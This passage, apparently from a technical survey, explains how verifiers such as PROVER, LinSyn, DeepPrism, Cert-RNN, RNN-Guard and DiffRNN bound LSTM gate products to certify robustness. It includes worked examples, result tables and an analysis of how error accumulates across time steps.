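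Each gate product needs an upper and a lower plane. With three gate products per entry at each frame, a cell with 64 entries that processes 20 frames needs 7,680 planes. The planes depend on the perturbation size, because a larger ε widens the rectangles. Ko and colleagues find the certified radius by binary search over ε, so they must compute new planes for each value they try.

Ko and colleagues needed about four hours on a server with 16 GPUs to verify 1,000 inputs to LSTMs with four frames, or nearly four GPU-minutes per input. For an LSTM with 32 hidden units that classifies handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image dataset, the average certified radius under the L∞ norm was 0.020. The attack they ran for comparison needed an average change of 0.255 to alter the classification. The true threshold lies between these two figures, which differ by a factor of about thirteen, but the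 figures alone do not show how much of the gap comes from loose planes and how much from a weak attack.

Ryou and colleagues object that gradient descent requires too much computation and is not guaranteed to converge to the best plane. Later methods replace it. Cert-RNN, a verifier based on zonotopes, derives its bounds from a case-by-case analysis of the product, while PROVER and its successors keep planes and use linear programming.

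### Sampling a plane and shifting it

A linear program finds the best value of a linear objective under linear constraints, and solvers handle small ones almost instantly. The search for a plane is nearly of this kind. For any fixed point (x, y), the height A·x + B·y + C is a linear function of the three unknown coefficients. The difficulty is that the plane must stay below the surface at infinitely many points. PROVER therefore imposes the constraint at only finitely many. It draws 100 points at random from the rectangle and solves

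```
minimize    Σ [ h(xᵢ, yᵢ) − (A·xᵢ + B·yᵢ + C) ]
subject to  A·xᵢ + B·yᵢ + C ≤ h(xᵢ, yᵢ)   for i = 1, …, 100
```

where h is σ(x)·tanh(y) or σ(x)·y. The result fits the samples as closely as possible, but it may rise above the surface between or beyond them, in which case it is unsound.

PROVER repairs the plane by changing only its constant, C. Let F(x, y) be the surface minus the plane, and let Δ be the smallest value of F on the whole rectangle. If Δ is negative, the plane rises above the surface by as much as |Δ|. PROVER replaces C with C + Δ, which changes the difference at every point from F to F − Δ. Since F is never smaller than Δ, the new difference is never negative and the shifted plane is sound. The shifted plane touches the surface where F was smallest, so no smaller shift would have been enough.

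For example, suppose σ(x)·y is sampled on the square [−1, 1] × [−1, 1] at only four points, x = ±0.8 and y = ±0.8. One solution of the linear program is the plane 0.5y − 0.152. At the corner (1, −1) this plane is at −0.652 and the surface is at −0.731, so the plane is too high by 0.079. The violation is the same at (−1, 1) and no larger anywhere else. Shifting the plane down by 0.079 gives 0.5y − 0.231, which has the smallest central gap that any sound plane can have here.

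The guarantee depends on finding the true minimum of F. If a numerical search returned a value that was slightly too high, the shifted plane could still cut through the surface. PROVER uses the fact that a smooth function on a closed rectangle takes its minimum at a corner, at a point on an edge where the slope along the edge is zero, or at an interior point where both slopes are zero. For σ(x)·tanh(y), with s = σ(x) and t = tanh(y), the candidates are:

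```
corners              the four endpoint pairs
edges with x fixed   1 − t² = B/s
edges with y fixed   s(1 − s) = A/t
interior             s⁴ − (2+B)s³ + (1+2B)s² − B·s − A² = 0
```

The quartic comes from setting both slopes to zero, s(1−s)t = A and s(1−t²) = B, and eliminating t. Squaring the first equation can introduce extra solutions, but they are harmless because F can't be below its minimum at any point of the rectangle. At most 16 points need checking. For σ(x)·y, only the corners and the solutions of s(1 − s) = A/y need checking, because a saddle has no interior minimum and F is linear in y along the edges where x is fixed.

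Ryou and colleagues also prove that, as the number of samples grows, the volume left by the plane approaches the minimum with high probability. This result applies to each product separately, and planes that each minimize volume may not be the best set for proving a property of the whole network. PROVER therefore has a second version that combines several planes per product and tunes the mixture to the property.

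Linear programming made the search much faster. Ryou and colleagues compared the methods on a 32-unit LSTM that reads an MNIST image in seven frames. They perturbed only the first frame, so the change passed through all seven steps, and averaged the running time over ten images.

| Method | Time per image |
|---|---|
| PROVER, one plane from linear programming | 65 s |
| PROVER, several planes combined | 348 s |
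| POPQORN | 2,160 s |

The single-plane version was about 33 times faster than POPQORN, and both versions certified larger perturbations than POPQORN did at every frame position. Ten images is a small sample for judging precision, but the speed difference is large enough to matter. Ryou and colleagues report that POPQORN did not scale to their speech classifiers. STR-Cert, a later verifier for networks that read text in images, applies PROVER's planes to LSTM layers.

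### Planes for arbitrary functions

PROVER's list of candidate points depends on the derivatives of sigmoid and tanh, so a network designer who replaces either function has to work out a new list. Paulsen and Wang built LinSyn to remove this step. LinSyn needs only the function's definition and an interval for each argument.

LinSyn also begins with samples and a linear program, but it spaces the points evenly and uses the exact formula for the volume under the plane, where PROVER uses a sum over random samples. PROVER's objective is slightly off-centre because the mean of 100 random points typically misses the centre of the rectangle by about 3% of its width in each direction. LinSyn then estimates the worst violation with a fast local search. Because this search can miss the true minimum, LinSyn adds a margin of slightly more than one millionth and passes the shifted plane to dReal, a solver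 for nonlinear inequalities.

dReal divides the rectangle into smaller and smaller boxes and uses interval arithmetic to look for one that could contain a violation. If it rules out every box, the bound is proved. If it can't, LinSyn moves the plane by another millionth and tries again. The local search affects only speed and tightness, since LinSyn never accepts a plane without dReal's proof. Synthesizing a pair of bounds typically takes less than a hundredth of a second.

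Paulsen and Wang tested LinSyn on LSTMs with 64 hidden units that classify film reviews as positive or negative. They let each entry of the first word's vector change by up to 0.04 and counted only reviews that the network classified correctly without perturbation. They compared LinSyn with tools including AutoLiRPA, a general library that bounds the factors separately and then the multiplication. The times are totals for the whole test.

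| Gate and candidate functions | AutoLiRPA | LinSyn |
|---|---|---|
| sigmoid and tanh | 93% in 37 s | 91% in 1,074 s |
| log-log curve in place of the standard functions | 16% in 1,072 s | 82% in 2,859 s |

On the standard LSTM, the more elaborate method certified slightly less and took 29 times as long. In a separate run, POPQORN certified 93% in 1,517 seconds, while LinSyn certified 90%. Paulsen and Wang explain that x and y are separate variables in the product, so bounding the factors one at a time loses little. The small penalties calculated earlier, 2% and 10% of the central gap, fit this explanation. In the activation function x·σ(x), however, both factors depend on the same variable, and bounding the function as a whole works better. On feed-forward image classifiers with this activation, LinSyn certified 76% of MNIST inputs and AutoLiRPA 34%.

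The comparison on the standard LSTM uses only one perturbation size, and every method succeeds on at least nine in ten reviews at that size. This leaves little room for a better plane to improve the results, but harder settings could show larger differences between the methods.

### Volume and flatness

Lin and colleagues try to choose better planes by changing the objective in their verifier, DeepPrism. PROVER solves one linear program for each plane, which they argue neglects the relationship between the two planes. DeepPrism solves a single program for both. Over the rectangle, the two planes and four vertical sides enclose a solid that contains the surface, and the program minimizes a mixture of this solid's volume and surface area.

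For the volume they use the height of the solid at its centre, that is, the upper plane's central height minus the lower plane's. The surface area isn't linear in the coefficients, so they substitute a quantity that rises with it: how far each corner of a plane lies above or below that plane's centre, added up over the four corners of both planes. The objective is

```
α·height + (1 − α)·(sum of the eight corner deviations)
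```

Lin and colleagues tried values of α in steps of 0.001 and chose 0.674, which gave the best average margin between the correct class and the other classes.

Solving for both planes at once gives the same planes as solving for each separately, because each constraint and each corner deviation involves only one plane, and the height is a difference between one term for each plane. The volume part of DeepPrism's objective is the same as LinSyn's objective and the limit of PROVER's as the number of samples grows, so the new part is the penalty on tilt.

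That penalty is heavy enough that the published objective can be lower for a loose pair of planes than for an exact one. If a plane rises by a from the centre of the rectangle to one side and by b from the centre to an adjacent side, its four corner deviations sum to 4·max(|a|, |b|). Suppose the surface is the plane 2x + y on the square [−1, 1] × [−1, 1]. Using it as both bounds leaves no gap and gives an objective of 0.326·16 ≈ 5.2. The looser pair x + y − 1 and x + y + 1 gives 0.674·2 + 0.326·8 ≈ 4.0. For any α up to 2/3, horizontal planes are among the optimal choices, because tilting a lower plane by one unit in both directions can raise its centre by at most two units but adds four to the sum. The chosen value, 0.674, is just above this threshold.

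Lin and colleagues found that such planes certified more on MNIST. They drew 100 test images, skipped misclassified ones, and counted any attempt longer than 120 seconds as a failure. In the following results, each image has four frames, all of which may change by up to 0.012, and every verifier uses a single pair of bounds per product. RNN-Guard, the third verifier, uses a variant of zonotopes.

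| Hidden units | Layers | RNN-Guard | PROVER | DeepPrism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1 | 40% | 45% | 83% |
| 32 | 2 | 25% | 49% | 68% |
| 32 | 3 | 20% | 25% | 59% |
| 64 | 1 | 53% | 81% | 88% |
| 128 | 1 | 62% | 86% | 93% |

DeepPrism certified 83% on the smallest network, almost twice PROVER's share, and the average time rose only from 1.47 to 1.79 seconds. The advantage shrank to seven percentage points at 64 and 128 units.

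The gains on speech are much smaller. On spoken digits, DeepPrism certified 88% to PROVER's 86% with a perturbation of −90 dB, and 72% to 70% at −80 dB. On Google Speech Commands, a dataset of single spoken words from 35 classes, DeepPrism certified 46% to PROVER's 44% at −100 dB, and both certified 14% at −90 dB. In a test of this size, a two-point difference is about two recordings. On film reviews, DeepPrism led by 11 points at ε = 0.07 but only one at ε = 0.09.

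Lin and colleagues' baseline figures for PROVER on spoken digits match those that Ryou and colleagues had reported, but their MNIST figures do not. For a network the same size as the smallest in the table, Ryou and colleagues had certified 89% with single planes at ε = 0.01, while Lin and colleagues report 45% for PROVER at 0.012. The two groups trained their own networks and used different perturbation sizes, so the figures don't contradict each other, but they don't show how much of the 38-point lead would carry over to another network.

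The reason for the lead is also unclear. Minimizing volume can't explain it, because PROVER already minimizes volume approximately. Flatter planes pass smaller coefficients to earlier steps, which may limit the growth of errors during back-substitution. Alternatively, the software may scale the two terms differently from the published formula. A run with α = 1, which removes the penalty on tilt, would help distinguish these explanations, but Lin and colleagues give no certified accuracy for that setting.

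## Tracking shared dependence with zonotopes and differential bounds

Back-substitution recovers the link between two quantities by going back to the inputs they share. A zonotope carries that link forward through the sequence. It describes several variables at once as a centre plus multiples of noise symbols e₁, …, e_N, each of which can take any value in [−1, 1]:

```
z = α₀ + α₁·e₁ + … + α_N·e_N
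```

The vector α₀ is the centre, and entry k of α_i is how far symbol e_i can move variable k. For an L∞ perturbation of radius ε, each number in a perturbed frame starts with its own symbol, with coefficient ε. The range of a variable is its centre plus or minus the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients.

Two variables that use the same symbol move together. For example, let

```
x = 0.5 + 0.3e₁ + 0.1e₂
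y = 0.4 + 0.3e₁ − 0.1e₂
```

Here x lies in [0.1, 0.9] and y in [0, 0.8], so interval arithmetic puts x − y in [−0.7, 0.9]. Subtracting the two forms cancels e₁ and leaves 0.1 + 0.2e₂, which lies in [−0.1, 0.3]. This range is exact because zonotopes lose no precision on weighted sums. An LSTM's pre-activations are all weighted sums, so precision is lost only in the sigmoid and tanh functions and in the products.

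To pass a zonotope through a curve, the verifier encloses the curve between two parallel lines. It then replaces the curve with the line midway between them and adds a new error symbol to cover the distance from that line to either bound. On [−1.2, 1.2] the sigmoid stays within 0.012 of the line 0.5 + 0.224x, so with x = 1.2e₁ it becomes 0.5 + 0.269e₁ + 0.012e₂. The earlier memory entry 0.5·σ(x) + 0.5·σ(−x) always equals 0.5, but intervals could only place it in [0.231, 0.769]. In zonotope form the e₁ terms cancel, leaving 0.5 + 0.006e₂ + 0.006e₃, or [0.488, 0.512]. A small width remains because the two sigmoids have separate error symbols, although their actual errors cancel.

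### Multiplying two zonotopes

If x = x₀ + Σ a_i·e_i and y = y₀ + Σ b_i·e_i, multiplying them out gives

```
x·y = x₀y₀ + Σ (x₀b_i + y₀a_i)·e_i + (Σ a_i·e_i)·(Σ b_j·e_j)
```

The first two terms have the form of a zonotope. The last term is quadratic, so the verifier has to cover it with a new symbol. The simplest cover has the coefficient (Σ|a_i|)·(Σ|b_j|), which is width(x)·width(y)/4, the same as the central gap of a McCormick plane. In the example, that coefficient is 0.4·0.4 = 0.16. A closer look at the quadratic term shows that it equals 0.09e₁² − 0.01e₂² and so lies in [−0.01, 0.09]. Covering exactly that range shifts the centre by 0.04 and needs a coefficient of only 0.05:

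```
x·y = 0.24 + 0.27e₁ − 0.01e₂ + 0.05e₃
```

| Method | Bounds on x·y |
|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | [0, 0.72] |
| Zonotope, simplest cover | [−0.24, 0.64] |
| Zonotope, exact range of the quadratic term | [−0.09, 0.57] |
| True range | [0, 0.56] |

The zonotopes give tighter upper bounds than the interval but looser lower bounds, so tracking shared dependence doesn't guarantee a narrower range for each variable.

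Every gate product adds at least one symbol, so a cell with 64 entries adds at least 3,840 over 20 frames. Each new pre-activation needs a coefficient for every symbol that reaches it. Over the whole sequence, the recurrent weight matrices alone require about 600 million multiplications, compared with about 330,000 to run the network once. The number of multiplications grows with the square of the sequence length, as it does for back-substitution. Merging old symbols saves time but discards the dependence they recorded.

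Richer sets keep more of the product but grow faster. *Data-Driven Nonconvex Reachability Analysis using Exact Set Propagation* (2026) uses polynomial zonotopes, which allow products of symbols and so can keep the quadratic terms. Multiplying a form with h₁ terms by one with h₂ terms then produces up to h₁ + h₂ + h₁h₂ terms, or 10,200 when each form has 100.

A hybrid zonotope adds symbols that can only be −1 or 1, which lets it represent a union of many polytopes. In *Automated Functional Decomposition for Hybrid Zonotope Over-approximations with Application to LSTM Networks*, Glunt, Siefert and colleagues (2025) built one for a five-unit LSTM that predicts a noisy sine wave. They rewrote each product s·t as (s + t)²/4 − (s − t)²/4, so they needed piecewise-linear approximations only for functions of one variable. The resulting set has 8,841 continuous symbols, 4,295 binary symbols and 4,615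 constraints. It covers a single step from a known state, where the forget product is linear because the old cell state is a constant.

### Cert-RNN

*Cert-RNN* (Du, Ji and colleagues, 2021) uses ordinary zonotopes and is designed to make each new symbol as small as possible. For tanh on [l, u], the upper and lower bounding lines both have the slope of the chord between the endpoints, (tanh(u) − tanh(l))/(u − l). Each line touches the curve at a point of tangency, or at an endpoint if the tangency falls outside the interval. DeepZ, an earlier zonotope method for feed-forward networks, instead uses the smaller of the curve's slopes at the two endpoints.

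On [−4, 0], Cert-RNN's chord has slope 0.250 and its new symbol has a coefficient of 0.269. DeepZ's lines have slope 0.001, and the coefficient is 0.497. Cert-RNN thus keeps much more of the dependence on the input, but its output range is [−1.54, 0], although tanh never falls below −1. DeepZ's range is exact. Du and colleagues acknowledge that minimizing the new symbol's coefficient does not always give the narrowest output.

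Their worked example, a two-unit plain recurrent network, includes this interval. The printed calculation omits the constant that places the zonotope midway between the two lines, so it gives [0.988, 1.370] for the score of the correct class, while the true values lie between 1.76 and 2.00. Restoring the constant gives [1.76, 2.14], and the proof still succeeds.

For σ(x)·tanh(y), the verifier needs two parallel planes, A·x + B·y + C₁ below the surface and A·x + B·y + C₂ above it. The new symbol has the coefficient (C₂ − C₁)/2. Bounding the sigmoid, the tanh and their product separately would add three symbols for each of the LSTM's two σ(x)·tanh(y) products and two for σ(x)·y, a total of eight per memory entry per frame. Cert-RNN bounds each gate product as a whole, so it adds only three.

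The planes come from formulas, so the verifier solves no optimization problem for them. There are nine cases, because x and y can each be nonnegative, nonpositive or of either sign. When x lies in [x₁, x₂] and y in [y₁, y₂], with both nonnegative, the slopes are

```
A = (σ(x₂) − σ(x₁))·(tanh(y₂) + tanh(y₁)) / (2(x₂ − x₁))
B = (σ(x₂) + σ(x₁))·(tanh(y₂) − tanh(y₁)) / (2(y₂ − y₁))
```

Each slope is the average of the slopes along two opposite edges of the rectangle. The lower plane passes through the surface at the corners (x₁, y₂) and (x₂, y₁), and the upper plane is tangent to the surface. The case where x is nonpositive and y is nonnegative is the most complicated, with five alternative constructions. Whenever y can have either sign, Du and colleagues set A = 0, which removes the gate's pre-activation from the planes. This widens the gap between the planes only a little if y's range is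 centered on zero, but for a plain product s·z with z between −0.1 and 1, it makes the gap about 1.8 times as wide as necessary.

The product σ(x)·y has three cases, which depend only on the bounds of y. The sigmoid factor is always positive, so the sign of y determines whether the curve in x keeps its shape or turns upside down.

The printed formula for nonnegative x and y is not always sound. It relies on the surface being concave, but σ(x)·tanh(y) is saddle-shaped near the axes, where a tangent plane cuts through it. On the square [0, 0.5] × [0, 0.5], the tangent plane has C₂ = −0.006, so at the origin it lies 0.006 below a surface it should bound from above. A sound plane with the same slopes needs C₂ = 0, which raises the new symbol's coefficient from 0.011 to 0.014. The lower plane is sound. If the software uses the printed formula, the certified radii below are not strict guarantees.

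Du and colleagues compared Cert-RNN with POPQORN, which finds planes by gradient descent, on 1,000 correctly classified handwritten digits. They let one frame vary at a time and recorded the smallest certified radius over all frames. The "separate" column gives results for the variant that bounds the factors one at a time. Running times are averages in minutes.

| Model | POPQORN radius | Cert-RNN radius | Separate radius | POPQORN time | Cert-RNN time |
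|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM-1-32 | 0.0152 | 0.0187 | 0.0132 | 46.78 | 2.66 |
| LSTM-1-128 | 0.0143 | 0.0184 | 0.0113 | 53.09 | 3.98 |
| LSTM-2-32 | 0.0147 | 0.0176 | 0.0132 | 150.00 | 8.42 |
| LSTM-4-32 | 0.0093 | 0.0095 | 0.0071 | 551.70 | 29.24 |
| LSTM-7-32 | 0.0054 | 0.0056 | 0.0031 | 1,522.77 | 90.99 |

The best-known result from this comparison, a radius 1.86 times as large as POPQORN's, comes from a plain recurrent network. On the nine LSTMs tested, the radius is only 2% to 29% larger. The speed-up is more consistent, at 11 to 21 times. Du and colleagues also report a 23-fold speed-up for LSTM-1-32, but their running times for that model give about 18.

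They describe the first number in a model's name as its number of layers and the second as its number of hidden units, but the first number probably counts frames. They say that inputs to RNN-2-32 have two frames, and all the first numbers they use (1, 2, 4, 7 and 14) divide the 28 rows of an image evenly. If so, LSTM-1-32 takes one step from a zero state and never uses its forget gate or recurrent weights. The models that would carry memory over several steps, LSTM-4-32 and LSTM-7-32, show almost no gain in radius.

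The larger radii seem to come from bounding each gate product as a whole. Du and colleagues instead attribute them to zonotopes, which preserve dependence, and describe POPQORN as using interval arithmetic. But POPQORN also preserves dependence, through back-substitution, and the zonotope variant that bounds the factors of each product separately has a smaller radius than POPQORN on all nine LSTMs. In Paulsen and Wang's film-review test, bounding the factors separately did not worsen the results, but they used back-substitution, so their test does not measure the effect of the extra symbols in a zonotope.

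On an LSTM that classifies film reviews, Cert-RNN certified an average radius of 0.0080 around a single word's vector, while POPQORN needed more than 24 hours for one word. Du and colleagues also let all frames vary at once, but only for plain recurrent networks. The average radius fell from 0.0157 to 0.0126 with two frames and from 0.0270 to 0.0127 with 14 frames.

### InterZono

*RNN-Guard* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2023) extends this approach to attacks that can change all of an LSTM's input frames together. The paper presents its method as the first certified defence against such attacks, although the speech verifier of Ryou and colleagues had already allowed changes throughout a recording. When more frames vary, the pre-activation intervals widen, and a pair of parallel planes fits less well over them.

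The InterZono set is the intersection of two zonotopes. The main zonotope uses Cert-RNN's planes and carries the shared symbols. The other, called the support domain, starts as a box after each nonlinear operation. For σ(x)·tanh(y), the box comes from the interval multiplication rule. The verifier applies weighted sums to each zonotope separately. To find a variable's range, it takes the higher of the two lower bounds and the lower of the two upper bounds, then uses this range to choose the next planes.

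In the earlier product example, the zonotope gave [−0.09, 0.57] and intervals gave [0, 0.72], so intersecting them gives the tighter range [0, 0.57]. For tanh on [−4, 0], the box removes the impossible values below −1 that Cert-RNN's lines allow.

The proof that InterZono is tighter relies on the zonotope and the box both containing every value that the operation can produce. Their intersection therefore contains every such value too, and it is never larger than either set. This proves only that InterZono is at least as tight, since a box that contains the whole zonotope adds nothing. The extra box does not change how the running time scales, because building it requires only the variable ranges.

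Zhang and colleagues measured the gain on two review datasets, Rotten Tomatoes and Yelp. They also tested gated recurrent units (GRUs), which are simpler and have no separate cell state. Certified accuracy here is a share of the whole test set.

| Data and model | Ordinary zonotope | InterZono |
|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes, LSTM, 32 units | 6.80% | 14.81% |
| Rotten Tomatoes, LSTM, 64 units | 5.79% | 10.58% |
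| Yelp, LSTM, 32 units | 15.67% | 27.37% |
| Yelp, LSTM, 64 units | 14.32% | 22.60% |
| Rotten Tomatoes, GRU, 32 units | 17.38% | 17.83% |
| Yelp, GRU, 64 units | 28.81% | 29.44% |

The largest improvement, a factor of 2.18, is in the first row. Running times were the same on Rotten Tomatoes, at about 74 seconds for the test set, but about 20% longer on Yelp for the smaller LSTM. Zhang and colleagues say the gains on GRUs are small because GRUs have fewer nonlinear operations.

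They do not state the perturbation size for this comparison. The networks' ordinary accuracies closely match those they report for networks trained with RNN-Guard, so these networks may have been trained the same way, and the factor of 2.18 may not carry over to an LSTM trained in the usual way.

InterZono is more precise than an ordinary zonotope, but it isn't the most precise option. In the MNIST tests of Lin and colleagues, PROVER and DeepPrism certified more inputs than RNN-Guard at every setting. With seven frames and 32 units, RNN-Guard certified 7%, PROVER 14% and DeepPrism 53%. This is probably because a zonotope fixes one pair of parallel planes when it reaches a product, while back-substitution can use upper and lower planes with different slopes. The speech and text results are harder to use because RNN-Guard's certified accuracies are listed as the same on spoken digits as on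 film reviews (51%, 39%, 27%, 11% and 0% at successive perturbation sizes), which suggests a copying error.

### Bounding the difference between two networks

Engineers often compress a trained network before putting it on a phone or other small device, for example by storing its weights with fewer digits. They then need to know how much the outputs can change. *DIFFRNN* (Mohammadinejad, Paulsen and colleagues, 2020) addresses this problem for two recurrent networks, f and f′, with the same structure and slightly different weights. Its verifier, DiffRNN, tries to prove that |f′(x) − f(x)| stays below a chosen limit for every input x in a given set.

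An existing verifier can bound each network separately and subtract the results, but this discards most of the information about what the networks have in common. Intervals don't track the shared inputs. Linear bounds and zonotopes do, but they still lose precision on nonlinear functions. When both networks compute σ(x) on [−1.2, 1.2], each copy has its own error symbol of size about 0.012. The linear parts cancel but the errors add up, so the computed bounds on the difference are [−0.023, 0.023], although the true difference is 0.

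These errors build up across a network. Mohammadinejad and colleagues used POPQORN to bound the difference between the outputs of two identical networks, which is always zero. POPQORN could not prove any bound below 2.0, while DiffRNN could prove every positive bound.

DiffRNN makes the difference between matching neurons a variable of its own. If a pre-activation is a = W·h + V·x in one network and a′ = W′·h′ + V′·x in the other, then

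```
a′ − a = W′·(h′ − h) + (W′ − W)·h + (V′ − V)·x
```

With identical weights and starting states, every term is zero. After the sigmoid, the difference is σ(a + d) − σ(a), where d = a′ − a. This difference increases with d, so its extremes lie at the ends of d's interval. For a fixed d, its size is greatest at a = −d/2. If a lies in [−2, 2] and d in [−0.01, 0.01], the two sigmoid values differ by at most 0.0025, while subtracting their intervals gives a bound of 0.76.

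The forget product has four variables: the pre-activation x, the old memory entry y, and their differences d_x and d_y.

```
σ(x + d_x)·(y + d_y) − σ(x)·y = [σ(x + d_x) − σ(x)]·y + σ(x + d_x)·d_y
```

Because the sigmoid is positive, this expression increases with d_y, which leaves three variables to search. With x in [−2, 2], y in [−1, 1] and both differences within 0.01, the products differ by less than 0.012. Subtracting separate intervals for the two products gives a bound of 1.77. DiffRNN treats the other gate products the same way. A global optimizer estimates the extremes, and dReal, the solver that LinSyn also uses, checks them. If dReal cannot confirm a bound, DiffRNN widens it by 0.01 and tries again.

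DiffRNN stores the differences as plain intervals, so it does not track how the difference in one neuron depends on the difference in another. It also relies on POPQORN for the ranges of h and c.

Mohammadinejad and colleagues rounded weights from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. They used 100 test inputs per network and two kinds of input set. In the first, every number could change by 1% of its range, and in the second, three randomly chosen numbers could take any value. The network for the activity data classifies statistics from phone motion sensors as walking, sitting and so on.

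| Networks | Limit on the difference | DiffRNN proofs | POPQORN proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain recurrent, MNIST | 1 | 502 of 600 | 141 of 600 |
| Plain recurrent, activity data | 2 | 598 of 600 | 478 of 600 |
| LSTM, activity data | 0.1 | 600 of 600 | 0 of 600 |

The LSTM result is strong for rounding to 16 bits, since the outputs typically range from −20 to 20 and a limit of 0.1 is tight by comparison. The margin between two classes can change by at most twice the limit, so the compressed network must choose the same class as the original wherever the original's winning margin exceeds 0.2. But rounding to 16 bits changes each weight very little, and the tests do not cover stronger compression such as removing connections. The average times listed for these LSTMs, between 11,820 and 34,766 seconds, exceed the stated limit of 30 minutes per problem. They may be totals for 100 inputs, which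 would mean two to six minutes per input.

Neither POPQORN nor DiffRNN proved anything about LSTMs trained on MNIST. The outputs typically lie between −10 and 10, so two typical outputs can't differ by more than 20, but POPQORN could not establish even that limit. DiffRNN's difference intervals began to loosen after two time steps, and dReal then had to search much larger regions.

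## How error accumulates in the cell and hidden states

A verifier works through an LSTM one step at a time, using the ranges it computes for the cell and hidden states at one step to compute the ranges at the next. If those ranges are wider than necessary, the excess carries into every later gate product. How quickly it grows depends on the gate values, the magnitude of the cell state and the recurrent weights.

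### Uncertainty in one memory entry

Suppose the memory entry c lies within a radius r of a central value c₀, the forget gate within φ of f₀, and the new content i·g within ρ of u₀. Writing δ for each deviation from the centre, the cell update becomes

```
f·c + i·g = (f₀ + δf)·(c₀ + δc) + (u₀ + δu)
          = (f₀c₀ + u₀) + f₀·δc + c₀·δf + δf·δc + δu
```

The bracket in the second line is the new centre. Adding up the largest possible sizes of the other terms gives a bound on the new radius:

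```
r_new ≤ (f₀ + φ)·r + |c₀|·φ + ρ
```

The term (f₀ + φ)·r is inherited error, the old uncertainty multiplied by the largest value the gate can take. The term |c₀|·φ is gate error, which is proportional to the size of the stored value. For example, a gate that is wrong by 0.02 changes a stored value of 5 by 0.1 but has no effect on a stored value of 0. The last term, ρ, is new error from the input gate and the candidate.

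As an example, let f₀ = 0.9, |c₀| = 1 and ρ = 0.01, and let the memory start out exact, with r = 0. For the stored value to stay at 1, the new content has to average 0.1 per step. If φ also stays fixed, the radius after T steps is at most

```
r_T = (|c₀|·φ + ρ)·(1 − a^T)/(1 − a),   a = f₀ + φ
```

| Steps | φ = 0.02 | φ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.48 |
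| 20 | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| limit | 0.375 | 1.2 |

The gate's radius is 2.5 times larger in the right-hand column, but the limit is 3.2 times larger. The limit grows more because φ appears twice in the recursion, adding gate error at each step and slowing the decay of the inherited error.

A forget gate close to 1 preserves error for the same reason it gives an LSTM its long memory. With φ = 0.02 and everything else unchanged, the limit is 0.06 for f₀ = 0.5, 0.375 for f₀ = 0.9 and 3 for f₀ = 0.97.

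The comparison overstates the error for nearly open gates, because the sigmoid is flatter there. A pre-activation error that moves a gate from 0.9 to 0.92 moves a gate of 0.97 up by only about 0.006, which lowers the limit from 3 to about 0.7. Most of the remaining increase comes from new error, which the sigmoid's flatness doesn't reduce. But a nearly open gate also lets the stored value grow, and the error that the gate contributes grows in proportion. With new content of 0.1 per step, the memory settles at 1 when the gate is 0.9 and at about 3.3 when it is 0.97.

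### What bounding planes keep and lose

The recursion adds the maximum magnitude of every term, as interval arithmetic does. Bounding planes and zonotopes keep the signs of the linear terms f₀·δc and c₀·δf, so errors of opposite sign can cancel. They can't represent the product δf·δc exactly, so planes cover it with a gap between the upper and lower bounds, and zonotopes with a new noise symbol. The magnitude of this product can be as large as φ·r.

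Running the recursion with and without this product shows how much of the radius comes from it.

| φ | Steps | Without δf·δc | With δf·δc | Share due to the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10 | 0.195 | 0.212 | 8% |
| 0.02 | limit | 0.300 | 0.375 | 20% |
| 0.05 | 10 | 0.391 | 0.482 | 19% |
| 0.05 | limit | 0.600 | 1.200 | 50% |

The product φ·r adds little to the error when the perturbation is small and the sequence is short, because both radii are then small. Its share of the error grows with the perturbation and with the number of steps. Linear methods therefore tend to work well up to some perturbation size and then deteriorate quickly.

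The gaps also remain after back-substitution. In the formula Ko and colleagues derive for the bound on an LSTM's class score, every step contributes a constant and a term proportional to ε. The constant contains the offsets of that step's planes, multiplied by the coefficients that connect the step to the output. Back-substitution can cancel the linear terms of two steps against each other, but it cannot cancel their gaps.

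### Feedback through the hidden state

So far φ has been a fixed number. In an LSTM it depends on the hidden state, which in turn depends on the memory. Let the output gate have centre o₀ and radius ω. Let S be the sum of the absolute recurrent weights into the forget gate, and V the corresponding sum for the weights on the current frame. If every number in the frame can change by up to ε, then

```
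radius of h:                 η ≤ (o₀ + ω)·r + |tanh(c₀)|·ω
radius of pre-activation:    κ ≤ S·η + V·ε
radius of forget gate:       φ ≤ κ/4
```

where η stands for the largest such radius over all hidden entries. The factor 1/4 is the steepest slope of the sigmoid, which it has at 0. At a gate value of 0.9 the slope is only 0.09. The candidate is more exposed, because tanh has a slope of up to 1, so the same pre-activation error can move it four times as far as a gate.

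To see the effect, suppose that S = 1 and that each hidden entry's radius is a fifth of the memory's radius. The hidden state then adds at most 0.05·r to the gate's radius. Putting φ = 0.02 + 0.05·r into the earlier example gives

```
r_new ≤ 0.97·r + 0.05·r² + 0.03
```

| Steps | φ fixed at 0.02 | φ growing with r |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| 30 | 0.34 | 0.86 |

The radius levels off if φ is held constant, but with feedback it accelerates and grows without limit, because the recursion has no fixed point. The gate cannot exceed 1, so the growth eventually becomes linear, but by then the bounds are useless. The example also understates the growth, because it keeps ρ at 0.01 even though the input gate and the candidate depend on the same uncertain hidden state.

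Along the direct path through c, an error stays in its own memory entry and shrinks at every step, because the gate multiplying it is less than 1. The feedback path through h spreads the error to all the gates of all the entries, and the factor it contributes depends on the recurrent weights and the stored value, either of which can be large. If the stored value in the example were 2, the coefficient of r would be 1.02, and errors would grow even without the squared term. Some conditions on the weights prevent this growth, which allows guarantees for sequences of any length.

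Lin and Hong describe the same effect in plain recurrent networks, which have only the feedback path. The error from bounding an activation function returns through the recurrent connections and can build up from step to step.

### The position of the altered frame

If only one frame varies, the old memory is still a known constant when the network reads that frame. The product f·c then has only one varying factor, so the verifier has to bound two products of two varying factors per memory entry, i·g and o·tanh(c). From the next step on, all three gate products have two varying factors. A change to frame k of a sequence of T frames therefore gives 2 + 3(T − k) such products per entry. With seven frames, there are 20 if the first frame varies and 2 if the last one does.

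Ryou and colleagues observed the effect in their ten-image comparison of POPQORN and PROVER on seven-frame MNIST sequences. Early frames had smaller certified radii than late ones for POPQORN and both versions of PROVER. They attribute this to the approximation error at frame 1 passing through all the later frames before it reaches the classifying layer, while the error at frame 7 affects only the last step.

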